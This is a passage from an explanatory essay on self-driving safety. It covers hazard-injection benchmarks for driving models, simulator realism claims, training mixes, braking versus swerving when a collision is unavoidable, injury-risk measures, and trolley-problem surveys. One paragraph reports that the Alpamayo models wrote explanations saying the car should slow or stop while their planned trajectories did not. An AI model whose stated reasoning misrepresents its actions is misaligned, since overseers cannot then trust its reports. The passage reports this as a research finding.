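Theodoridis and colleagues started with 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from an NVIDIA driving dataset. The recorded cars were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. In each scene, the team found where the car's front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later and placed a computer-generated object there. The object is a standing pedestrian, a stationary car, or a pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s and reaches that point when the car does. The software draws the object into the relevant camera views and earlier frames, hides any part that should be behind something else, and changes only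 the pixels of the object and its shadow.

Each edited scene therefore has an otherwise identical version without the hazard. The team gave both versions to a model and checked both plans against the hazard. If the model ignores the hazard, the two plans are equally bad.

Four of the six models are vision-language-action models, which extend a vision-language model to output a trajectory. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, are world-action models, which start from a network that generates video. The table gives the percentage-point increase in safe plans when the object was 2 seconds away and visible to the model. A safe plan causes no at-fault collision and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays in the drivable area.

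| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
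| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

These are poor results for an easy task. A car at 40 km/h can stop within the distance it covers in 2 seconds at that speed by braking at about 2.8 m/s², less than half the rate in the scooter example. Yet 62 percent of the plans were unsafe even in the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian in NVIDIA's scenes. When a collision happened, AutoVLA, ReCogDrive and the two world-action models reduced the speed at contact by less than 2 km/h, while Alpamayo 1.5 reduced it by up to 10 km/h. The two Alpamayo models, both from NVIDIA, are at a disadvantage in the NAVSIM scenes, which have fewer cameras and longer gaps between frames than the models are designed for.

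Some of the hazards were too close for any driver to stop in time. At 0.5 seconds, even braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent the collision in 22 percent of the NAVSIM scenes and 28 percent of the NVIDIA scenes. Leaving out these scenes changed the gains by at most 0.2 points, so they don't explain the poor results.

The 22 and 28 percent figures also assume that the brakes act at once. If they do, a car travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h) or less can stop for a standing object half a second away. With the half-second reaction time used earlier, the car would reach the object before it began to brake, so braking could prevent practically none of the 0.5-second collisions. With the same reaction time and an object 1 second away, the car could stop only if it was travelling at 8 m/s or less.

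The artificial look of the objects doesn't seem to be the main cause either. A standard object detector found 99.3 percent of them. In a separate test, Theodoridis and colleagues used real stationary vehicles and changed only the speed the software reported to the model. ReCogDrive and the two world-action models produced no safe plans when the stationary vehicle was a second away or less.

The Alpamayo models also write a short explanation before each plan. With a pedestrian in the road, the models usually mentioned the person and wrote that the car should slow or stop, but the planned trajectory mostly didn't slow the car enough. When the team replaced the explanation with an order to stop immediately, both models still collided in most scenes. Developers therefore can't check a model's priorities by reading its explanations and have to measure the trajectory instead.

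ReactBench-AD scores a single four-second plan, but a real car replans many times a second. A model that doesn't react to the pedestrian in one plan might brake in the next, so failure rates on the road could be lower, at least for more distant hazards.

### Traffic that reacts

Another weakness of replaying a recording is that the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the tested car, as Waymo explains. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the vehicle behind may drive into it. In closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react to the tested car, so the one behind would brake too.

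A simulation's realism depends on how the simulated people behave. A network can learn that pushing into a small gap is safe if the other drivers always give way, and it may wait forever at a busy junction if they never do. The developer sets part of the trade-off between safety and progress, perhaps without noticing, by deciding how readily simulated drivers give way.

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data that change as the car moves. It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can alter the car's actions, the road layout and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would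 have recorded.

Waymo mentions using simulation to replay a case in which its car yielded and test whether it could safely have driven more confidently. This directly tests the trade-off between safety and progress. The result depends on what the simulated road user does when the car doesn't yield, which the original recording can't show.

Waymo calls the simulations "hyper-realistic" but gives no realism score in its announcement. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate such models will "most certainly lead to deaths". Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, asked where the ground truth is when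 one AI system tests another. Waymo replied by citing its crash record, which is relevant to whether its cars are safe but doesn't show whether a simulated child runs into the road as a real one would.

### Waabi's 99.7 percent

Waabi does publish a number. In March 2025, Urtasun announced that the company's simulator, Waabi World, had a realism score of 99.7 percent. Waabi recreates a real drive in the simulator, runs the same driving software in it and compares the two trajectories:

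realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Comparing matched drives is a sound method because it can reveal differences that overall statistics hide. Urtasun points out that a simulator could produce the right number of hard brakes for the wrong reasons. The software might brake for imaginary pedestrians in the simulator and for scraps of tyre on a real highway, yet the totals would match.

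The score is hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't say what the distance is measured against. If it is the distance travelled, a truck that drives for 20 seconds at 25 m/s covers 500 metres, and 0.3 percent of that is 1.5 metres. An average error of that size is tiny on an open road but can determine whether a truck hits a cyclist. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the driverless-car company Wayve, calls the match strong but says its significance is unclear without technical details.

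The examples in Urtasun's post are lane changes, merges and an exit ramp, with scores from 99.0 to 99.8 percent. None is an emergency, so the claimed 99.7 percent applies only to ordinary driving. Emergencies are hard to include because a matched comparison needs a real drive, and real emergencies are rare and dangerous, which is the main reason to simulate them. A company could supply some of the missing comparisons by publishing tests done on a closed track with dummies.

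### What the mix of scenarios teaches

A training set can teach a ranking of priorities that nobody chose. For example, if the oncoming lane is empty in every scooter scenario, swerving always works, and the network never has to learn that the centre line matters. Adding an oncoming lorry to half of the runs forces the network to check that lane before swerving.

Training with too few emergencies can weaken a network's existing reactions to them. Over three training stages, ReCogDrive's NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while its gain in safe plans for a stationary car 2 seconds ahead, at speeds below 20 km/h, fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The network's design also changed after the first stage, so training may not be the only cause, but developers shouldn't rely on a rising benchmark score.

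Theodoridis and colleagues then taught ReCogDrive to brake, starting from its second stage. Reinforcement learning looked unpromising because the network hardly ever proposed a safe plan to reward. Instead, they calculated target trajectories that follow the recorded path and stop one metre short of the object, braking at no more than 8 m/s². After only 276 training steps, the average gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 points to 41.4. The gain was 28.1 points for animals, which the training set didn't contain. The NAVSIM score fell only slightly, from 86.2 to 86.0.

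The targets always put braking along the original path ahead of swerving, even when braking can't prevent the collision and a swerve might. In the scooter case, training on them would teach the car to stay in its lane and hit the rider at a lower speed.

Training on too many emergencies can teach a car to overreact. If one in 1,000 people at the kerb steps into the road, and those about to step out are 20 times as likely as the others to turn towards it first, then someone who turns has about a 2 percent chance of stepping out. In a training set where half of the people step out, that chance is 95 percent, and a network trained on it will brake hard for almost everyone who turns. The real chance is still 2 percent, which is below the 4 percent at which hard braking became worthwhile in the earlier example with a car close behind.

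Theodoridis and colleagues guarded against this by making only a third of the training scenes hazardous. Another third contained the same kinds of object placed safely off the car's path, and the rest were unedited recordings. In ordinary scenes, retraining shortened the distance the network planned to travel by at least 20 percent in only 0.9 percent of cases, and the retrained network never planned to brake harder than 4.5 m/s². These results are encouraging, but if each scene stood for four seconds of city driving, the car would still slow down this way about eight times an hour. Some of these slowdowns may be sensible, and a closed-loop test with traffic behind the car would help show how many are not.

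Reusing test scenarios in training makes a driver look better than it is. Suppose a driver handles 90 percent of all situations and fails 23 of the 227 in ScenicRules. If the developer trains it on those 23 until it passes them, its score rises to 100 percent, but it may still fail almost one in ten situations outside the benchmark. Drawing new speeds and distances from the same ranges doesn't solve this, because the driver has already practised the situation. Developers need to keep some scenario descriptions out of training entirely. A driver that has practised with fallen scooter riders might then face a child chasing a ball for the first time in the test.

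## Choosing a manoeuvre when a collision cannot be avoided

Even a well-trained and well-tested car can face an unavoidable collision, which means that no manoeuvre within stated braking and steering limits would prevent every collision. The car's choice of manoeuvre can still affect how hard it hits and whom it hits. That choice can change with how the developer ranks collisions and measures harm, and with the braking and steering limits the developer assumes.

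### Two vehicles 12 metres ahead

Censi and colleagues compared two rankings on nuTonomy's research car, which was driving on the left at 9.5 m/s (21 mph). They gave its planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both coming towards the car at 1 m/s. One was correctly in the opposite lane, and the other was in the car's own lane, driving against the traffic. The team capped the car's braking at 3.5 m/s², which made a collision certain.

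If the car brakes in its lane, the gap after t seconds is

gap = 12 − 9.5t + ½ × 3.5t² − 1 × t

The last term accounts for the other vehicle's approach. The gap reaches zero after about 1.5 seconds, when the car has slowed to roughly 4.1 m/s.

In one run, the planner ranked all collisions equally and penalised each according to the car's expected forward speed at impact. It swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. Censi and colleagues give no impact speeds, but one extra metre of braking would cut the speed from 4.1 to 3.2 m/s and the car's kinetic energy by about 40 percent.

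In the other run, the planner gave avoiding collisions that were the car's fault priority over avoiding those that somebody else caused. A swerve would have made the car responsible for hitting a vehicle in its proper lane, so the planner kept the car in its own lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. This ranking sets no limit on how much faster an impact can be chosen to avoid fault, so the planner would hit a wrong-way vehicle at 20 m/s rather than brush one in the opposite lane at walking pace.

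A better argument for staying in lane is that swerving moves the danger onto people in the opposite lane, who have done nothing wrong. But a ranking can take this into account without putting fault above everything else. It could prioritise avoiding serious collisions, whoever causes them, and use fault to choose between collisions of similar severity. Both impacts in the experiment are fairly slow, so the car would probably still stay in its lane.

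The cost formula is also flawed, because it counts only the car's own speed. A stationary car scores zero even if a lorry hits it at 20 m/s.

### What makes a collision unavoidable

Braking at 8 m/s², the nuTonomy car would stop in 9.5²/(2 × 8) = 5.6 metres, which takes 1.2 seconds. The other vehicle would come 1.2 metres closer in that time, leaving 5.2 metres between them. Any braking above about 4.6 m/s² would stop the car before the two met. These figures assume that the brakes act at once, and a reaction time of half a second changes the result again.

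| Braking | Brakes act at once | Brakes act after 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² | Hits at 4.1 m/s | Hits at 6.9 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | Stops with 2.9 m left | Hits at 4.4 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | Stops with 5.2 m left | Hits at 0.5 m/s |

Stopping first doesn't guarantee safety, since the other vehicle could keep coming. At 1 m/s, though, it would take about five seconds to cover the 5.2 metres, which would give its driver plenty of time to brake.

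The car's earlier speed matters too. At 8.2 m/s instead of 9.5 m/s, it could have stopped in time even with the 3.5 m/s² cap, assuming the brakes act at once.

Researchers assume different braking rates when deciding whether a collision is avoidable. Ghazal and colleagues use 6.5 m/s² in their test. At that rate, the nuTonomy car would need 8.4 metres, including the margin, so the collision would count as avoidable. Theodoridis and colleagues treat a collision as impossible to prevent by braking only if 8 m/s² would not be enough.

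Censi and colleagues imposed their cap to show the effect of the rankings, but a production planner could create the same dilemma by accident if a comfort limit on braking stayed in force during an emergency. It would then choose which vehicle to hit when it could have stopped. Overestimating the available braking causes the opposite error. A planner that assumes 8 m/s² on a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² will calculate that it can stop, and may not search for a better manoeuvre until it is too late.

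For this reason, it seems unwise to give a car a separate "unavoidable collision" mode that switches on when a calculation fails. A planner can instead always include full braking among its candidate manoeuvres and compare them all by likely harm, using its best estimate of the road's grip. It then does not need to determine whether the collision is unavoidable.

### Which measure of harm?

Suppose one manoeuvre is certain to cause an impact at 4 m/s. Another has a 30 percent chance of causing an impact at 9 m/s and otherwise avoids a collision.

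| Measure | Certain impact at 4 m/s | 30% chance of 9 m/s | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact speed | 4 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | The 30% chance |
| Expected speed squared | 16 | 0.3 × 81 = 24.3 | The certain impact |

Measuring harm by speed or by squared speed leads to different choices when the chance of the faster impact is between about 20 and 44 percent. Squaring is usually better, because the energy in a crash grows with the square of the speed. Censi and colleagues use kinetic energy in their suggested rule about harm to people, but speed alone in the experiment in the same paper.

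Neither number measures injury directly. An injury-risk curve does, by giving the probability of an injury of some severity at each speed. Researchers usually fit it to crash records by logistic regression:

P(v) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bv))

Here v is the impact speed, and a and b are the fitted parameters. The curve is S-shaped, so an extra 5 km/h matters most near the middle of the curve and little at either end.

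*Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits curves of this kind to GIDAS, a German database of investigated crashes. The probability of a severe or fatal injury is above 20 percent at 20 km/h and almost 80 percent at 60 km/h. A logistic curve through 20 and 80 percent at those speeds gives about 14.5 percent at 4 m/s and 37 percent at 9 m/s. The certain impact at 4 m/s therefore carries a 14.5 percent risk of severe or fatal injury, and the 30 percent chance of an impact at 9 m/s carries a risk of 0.3 × 37 = 11 percent. This curve ranks the two manoeuvres in the same order as expected speed does, and in the opposite order to speed squared.

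But GIDAS contains only crashes in which somebody was at least slightly hurt, so the curve overstates the danger of slow impacts, many of which hurt nobody. If half of all impacts at 4 m/s injure nobody and practically all impacts at 9 m/s injure someone, the risk from the certain impact falls to about 7 percent. It then becomes the better choice, and a developer using the uncorrected curve would pick the wrong manoeuvre.

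Other curves use the change in a vehicle's speed during the crash, as the Munich planner's harm estimate does. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) takes one such curve for each vehicle and combines them into the probability that at least one injury occurs:

P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

If the injury risks in two vehicles are 10 and 20 percent, P, the probability of at least one injury, is 28 percent. P is suitable for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, if the acceptance limit counts crashes with at least one injury. It is less suitable for choosing a manoeuvre because it doesn't reflect how many people are injured. P is 99 percent both for a crash with a 90 percent risk in each vehicle and for one with a 99 percent risk in one vehicle and none in the other, although the first crash injures almost twice as many people on average.

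Scales that combine several levels of injury can also go wrong in another way. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for how dangerous a perception error is, rates the severity of a collision with a vulnerable road user from 0 to 1. If death is at least 50 percent likely, the severity is between 0.8 and 1. Otherwise, if death or serious injury is at least 50 percent likely, it is between 0.4 and 0.8.

Suppose a planner used this scale and multiplied severity by the probability of a collision. A manoeuvre with a 60 percent chance of a collision that is certain to kill would score 0.6. A manoeuvre certain to cause a collision with a 95 percent chance of death or serious injury, including a 20 percent chance of death, would score 0.76. The planner would choose the first manoeuvre because its score is lower, even though it is three times as likely to kill. The scale may still work well for its intended purpose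 of ranking perception errors.

A developer could make an injury curve more accurate by adding the victim's age, but German law forbids the car from weighing people by such characteristics. The curve can still distinguish a cyclist from a car passenger, because that distinction is based on their physical protection.

### Choosing on uncertain measurements

All these measures depend on the other road user's position and speed, which the car can only estimate. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, average the severity over all the positions, headings and speeds the other road user might have. They also divide each vehicle into sections, such as front, middle and rear, and give every pair of sections its own severity function, so a front-to-side impact can count as worse than a front-to-rear impact at the same speed.

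To keep the calculation fast, the method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles that extend beyond its real outline, so the estimated probability of a collision is never too low. Overestimating is safer than underestimating when the car is trying to keep its distance. But when every option may end in a collision, the overestimate may be larger for one option than for another and change which one the car chooses. The method also assumes that the car knows its own motion exactly, which is doubtful once the tyres start to slide.

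The simplified scooter case shows how sure a car may need to be that the oncoming lane is clear before it swerves. If the car brakes in its lane, it will definitely hit the scooter at 6 m/s, so the expected square of the impact speed is 36. Suppose swerving would avoid the rider, but an undetected lorry may be coming the other way at 12 m/s. If the car is still travelling at 12 m/s, the two would collide at a closing speed of 24 m/s, which squares to 576. On this measure, swerving is better only if the chance of an undetected lorry is below 36/576, or about 6 percent. The real threshold should be somewhat higher, because a scooter rider suffers more at a given impact speed than a car passenger with a seat belt and an airbag.

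### The distance each manoeuvre needs

Leaving aside the reaction distance, which is the same for both, a car at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop when it brakes at a rate b. To move sideways by w metres with a lateral acceleration a, it needs v√(2w/a) metres. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed and the swerving distance only in proportion to it. The two are equal at

v = 2b√(2w/a)

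Above 7.6 m/s (17 mph), a car braking at 6 m/s² needs more distance to stop than it would need to move one metre sideways with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s². At 20 m/s (45 mph), it needs 33 metres to stop but only 13 to move over by a metre.

A failed swerve, though, is worse than braking. If the car in the scooter case steers without braking and still hits the rider, it does so at 12 m/s instead of 6. Swerving gives a lower expected impact speed than braking if it succeeds more than half the time, but a lower expected squared speed only if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time.

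In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) compared emergency braking with evasive steering in simulation. A truck blocks a T-junction while a car approaches at 30 to 72 km/h on a dry road. Across 1,165 combinations of speed and warning time, braking avoided 45 percent of collisions and steering avoided 81 percent. The average impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h.

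These averages probably count each avoided collision as zero, since the paper describes the remaining crashes as high-energy. If so, the runs that ended in a crash averaged about 34 km/h with braking and 47 km/h with steering, and few crashes were close to the 9 km/h average. Steering failed mostly in the hardest cases, so its higher average doesn't mean that it made those crashes worse.

The braking results also look worse than they should. According to the paper's formula, a car at 60 km/h on a dry road can stop if it has at least 0.85 seconds before the collision, or 1.35 seconds if it takes half a second to react. The simulations included warnings of up to 2.95 seconds, yet Arab and colleagues report that braking avoided no collisions above about 56 km/h. Unless they left out the longer warnings at higher speeds, their baseline brakes less well than the formula allows, and the real advantage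 of steering is smaller than reported.

Further results from the same study show where steering stops helping. With 0.7 seconds of warning or less, no strategy succeeded in more than 27 percent of runs. With one second of warning and a friction coefficient below 0.3, roughly that of packed snow, the car could not avoid the truck at any speed tested. In only eight runs that varied the width of the gap, an ordinary dodge never succeeded when the gap was narrow, while braking succeeded in half.

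Arab and colleagues also rate harm on a seven-level scale, from customer dissatisfaction (1) to death (7), and report averages. Steering lowered the loss by an average of 4.7 levels and braking by 3.3. But averaging treats the step from death to injury as equal to the step from damaged property to an unhappy customer, so the percentage of collisions avoided is easier to interpret.

### Steering at the limit of grip

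Braking and steering draw on the same grip. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) includes this limit in its vehicle model:

greatest sideways force = √((μF_z)² − F_x²)

μ is the friction coefficient of the road, F_z the load on the tyre and F_x the braking force. On a dry road with μ at 0.8, the tyres can produce about 7.8 m/s² in total. Braking at 6 m/s² leaves 5.1 for steering, while braking at 7.5 leaves only 2.3. A driver at the limit who eases off the brakes a little therefore gains a lot of steering.

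Finding the best combination in a fraction of a second is hard. Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dodging the Moose*, using a real electric car that detected a stationary obstacle at short notice. In the hardest test, the car was travelling at about 7 m/s (16 mph) and was 1.4 seconds from collision. Avoiding the obstacle required 95 percent of the sideways movement that full steering could produce. The standard optimising planner found no workable path within its computing limits. A simpler planner, which works out how far the car moves if it steers as hard as it can, supplied a path that avoided the obstacle.

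The car could have stopped without swerving, however. It was 9.8 metres from the obstacle, and with a half-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s² it needed 7.6 metres to stop. The planner's cost function penalises any departure from the desired speed, and in the fastest tests the car sped up because a faster car moves sideways sooner, which helps only if the swerve succeeds. In an example from Gharavi and colleagues, the planner steers at 53 percent of its maximum and doesn't brake when the weights are equal. With more weight on safety and less on holding speed and gentle steering, it steers fully and brakes at 35 percent.

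Learning methods do most of the heavy computation in advance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained a small network in simulation to dodge oncoming race cars, then put it in a one-tenth-scale model car. In head-on tests, the network avoided 6 collisions out of 10, compared with 1 out of 10 for an optimising planner. It computed each command in 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 13 for the planner. In side-on tests, it avoided only one more collision out of 10 than the planner did, and all the tests took place at 1 m/s.

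The network controls throttle and steering but cannot brake, so the experiment can't show whether swerving is better than braking. Its reward also has no penalty for a collision. After a crash, the network loses only the reward it would have earned by driving on, whether the impact is light or severe. This reward may be acceptable for learning how to handle a car at its limits, but something other than the network has to determine when to use that skill.

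These tests also do not show how such manoeuvres perform on a road with unknown grip. Gharavi and colleagues leave changes in friction to future work. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) notes that tyre models lose accuracy at the friction limit and that in some manoeuvres a mistimed change of steering cannot be undone. It argues for testing each manoeuvre across the range of road friction and starting conditions, which seems a minimum requirement before a car uses the manoeuvre near other people.

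The car must also recover after the manoeuvre. *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025) describes a controller that pushes a car to its limits to get round an obstacle. It aims for a speed of 20 m/s (45 mph) so that a human driver can safely take over, whereas a robotaxi would have to recover by itself.

### Should the car brake in its lane by default?

The main argument for braking in lane is that the car's information is uncertain. Braking reduces the impact speed even if the forecast is wrong, and it doesn't depend on the next lane being empty. It also keeps the car where other drivers expect it. If the obstacle turns out to be a plastic bag, the main danger of braking is a rear-end crash, whereas a needless swerve could also put the car in front of a lorry.

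Arab and colleagues' hazard analysis lists several ways an evasive manoeuvre can cause a second crash. An unnecessary manoeuvre can lead to a rear-end collision or a loss of control. One that starts too late can take the car into oncoming traffic, and one that lasts too long can leave it in an unsafe lane. The steering simulations don't appear to include traffic that the car might hit this way, so the 81 percent result is probably too optimistic for a busy road.

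However, a strict rule to brake without leaving the lane would make the car hit the fallen scooter rider even if the next lane were empty. Such a rule does more harm at higher speeds, because the car needs more distance to stop.

The car should brake by default. It should swerve when its sensors cover all the space it will need, the road has enough grip, and the expected harm is lower than with braking by a margin wide enough to allow for errors in the estimates.

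A car that has started to brake can still swerve. In the scooter case, the car has 9 metres left after its reaction time, which it covers in 0.75 seconds at 12 m/s. Moving over by a metre takes 0.63 seconds, so it has 0.12 seconds to confirm that the next lane is empty. If it brakes at 6 m/s² while it checks, then releases the brakes to steer, it has 0.18 seconds for the check. If it finds a lorry in that lane, it is already braking and has lost no stopping distance.

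## Whether the car should weigh one person against another

A car that can estimate the harm from each manoeuvre still needs a rule for dividing that harm between people. If a swerve would save three pedestrians but kill the passenger, someone has to decide whether three deaths are worse than one, and whether it matters that the passenger is a customer. Survey respondents strongly support saving more lives. Their support for ranking people by sex, fitness or status mostly disappears when they can reject the ranking, though the evidence on age is mixed.

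### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of about 1,900 US residents in total. In the first, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval was 23 percent. The two outcomes are equal if only the number of deaths matters, so respondents seem to have given extra weight to the passenger or to staying on course.

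Their answers changed when they were asked about buying a car. In the third survey, people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative to save more people. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person would like everyone else to ride in self-sacrificing cars.

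A law could require all cars to minimise deaths, but respondents disliked that too. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The law might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region and automated cars would halve that number. A one-year delay in adopting the cars would then mean 500 more deaths. If the law saved five more lives a year, it would take a century to make up for that delay.

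These purchase intentions are weak evidence about today's services. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes at the start of a new public issue might not last. Robotaxi passengers also don't buy the car, and probably few of them think about its crash software before a ride.

### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked about similar choices on a much larger scale. Their website opened in June 2016 and showed users a car that could not avoid killing someone. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, and each dilemma set one group of up to five characters against another. The published study covers 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* puts the number of volunteers at about 2.3 million.

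The dilemmas varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The team estimated the effect of each factor by averaging over the others. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. Since one group always died, the younger group survived in about three out of four choices.

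The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Users also favoured women, fitter people and people of higher status, but less strongly. They had only a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants driving a virtual-reality car also generally spared the greater number of people, even when that could mean sacrificing themselves.

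Moral Machine users were told for certain everyone's age and fate, information no car has. They also chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues caution policymakers against treating the results as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the Moral Machine had found a preference for inequality because it gave people no way to choose equality. For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about eight of the nine factors, one at a time. One group had to choose whom the car should kill, while the other could also answer that the car should treat both lives equally.

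When forced to choose between saving men and women, 87.7 percent of respondents saved women, but 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when it was an option. The two results are compatible because a forced choice records a slight preference the same way as a strong one. Someone who believes that sex should not matter may still pick the woman if the survey requires a choice.

In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's paper, the Moral Machine team argued that users who considered age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided on other grounds, such as always staying on course. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. That is true, but people clicking through an online game would have needed unusual discipline to do it.

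The team's objection to the wording is stronger, because the options that favoured one group included the word "kill" while the equal-treatment option did not. Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral version on 843 people, asking whether the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, but it was still 92.6 percent for sex and 84.7 percent for status.

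The Moral Machine experiment also collected data from 585,531 users who set sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The middle position meant equal treatment, but each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier forced choices, which probably pulled the results towards those choices.

| Factor | Moral Machine choices | Most common answer when equal treatment was an option | Most common slider setting |
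|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Strongly favoured more lives | Save more | Save more |
| Age | Strongly favoured the young | Equal treatment (about 80%) | Save the young |
| Crossing legally | Moderately favoured the lawful | Equal treatment, but 53.1% favoured the lawful in the reworded version | Save the lawful |
| Sex | Favoured women | Equal treatment (97.9%) | Equal treatment |
| Fitness | Favoured the fit | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
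| Social status | Favoured higher status | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Passenger or pedestrian | Weakly favoured pedestrians | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |

The preference for saving more people appears with all three methods, so it is unlikely to result from the wording. The preferences about sex, fitness and status disappear once people can reject them. It is still unclear whether people want age and lawfulness to count, because the answer depends on the method.

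"Treat equally" is also an incomplete instruction, because a car that ignores age and sex could still decide by the number of people, choose at random or always brake in its lane. In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 993 people compared a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether it had to swerve, with one that also considered personal features, and 89.9 percent preferred the first.

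### Five rules for the same crash

Suppose a car cannot stop before it reaches five pedestrians. If it brakes in its lane, each pedestrian has a 45 percent chance of surviving and the passenger has a 99 percent chance. If it swerves into a wall, the pedestrians are safe and the passenger has a 40 percent chance. On average, braking causes 2.76 deaths and swerving causes 0.6.

**Save the greater number.** Under this rule, the car should swerve. The rule gives every life the same weight, and the surveys support it, but a well-known objection is that it can require the car to kill someone when most people would probably consider that wrong. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him, and a rule that only minimises harm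 would require it to do so.

One explanation is the philosopher Philippa Foot's view that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save. The car did not cause the skid, so it would be killing one person to save others. In the wall example, the car itself threatens the pedestrians, so it would kill someone either way, and Foot's view allows it to kill fewer people.

**Protect the worst-off.** The philosopher Derek Leben proposes comparing everyone's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then choosing the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. Here the car brakes, because the lowest chance is then 45 percent rather than 40. The rule is somewhat appealing because it never sacrifices one person just to benefit a group. But the result would be the same with 50 pedestrians instead of five, and a car could hardly estimate survival well enough to tell 45 percent from 40. Keeling adds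 that the car may not even know how many people are involved.

**Protect the passengers.** This rule also makes the car brake. Its supporters can argue that a manufacturer has a special duty to its customers, and Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which participants favoured cars that protect their occupants at all costs. Mercedes appeared to take this position in 2016. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) quotes a headline from that year saying the company planned to let its cars kill pedestrians in some situations. Mercedes later corrected the statement, so the headline is poor evidence of how its cars work. The rule's weakness is that it puts pedestrians at risk for a ride they neither agreed to nor benefit from.

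**Choosing at random** with a coin toss gives both sides the same chance, whoever they are. In this example it would cause an average of 1.68 deaths, over one more than swerving. It makes more sense when the options are equally bad, such as hitting one stranger or another. Even then, it would make the car harder to predict for people trying to get out of its way.

**The car could refuse to rank people.** John Harris, another philosopher, objects that a car which targets some people rather than others is in effect judging who should live. In Nyholm's account, Harris wants such matters settled by slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. This is a good argument against letting a car punish jaywalkers or favour executives. But *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* points out that a car will react in some way even if nobody planned for the crash. If it brakes in its lane,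 the passenger in the wall example gets the same protection as under a passengers-first rule.

The most defensible policy seems to be for the car to ignore personal features, brake by default, and favor the larger group only when the difference in numbers is large and its estimates have low uncertainty. Five pedestrians against one passenger might meet that test, but two against one rarely would.

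### Do trolley cases tell us anything about driving?

Dilemmas like these are called trolley cases, after Foot's example of a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen unless the driver steers it towards one other. In a trolley case, a car has two options with known results, and neither can satisfy everyone affected. Several philosophers and engineers doubt that such cases help in designing cars.

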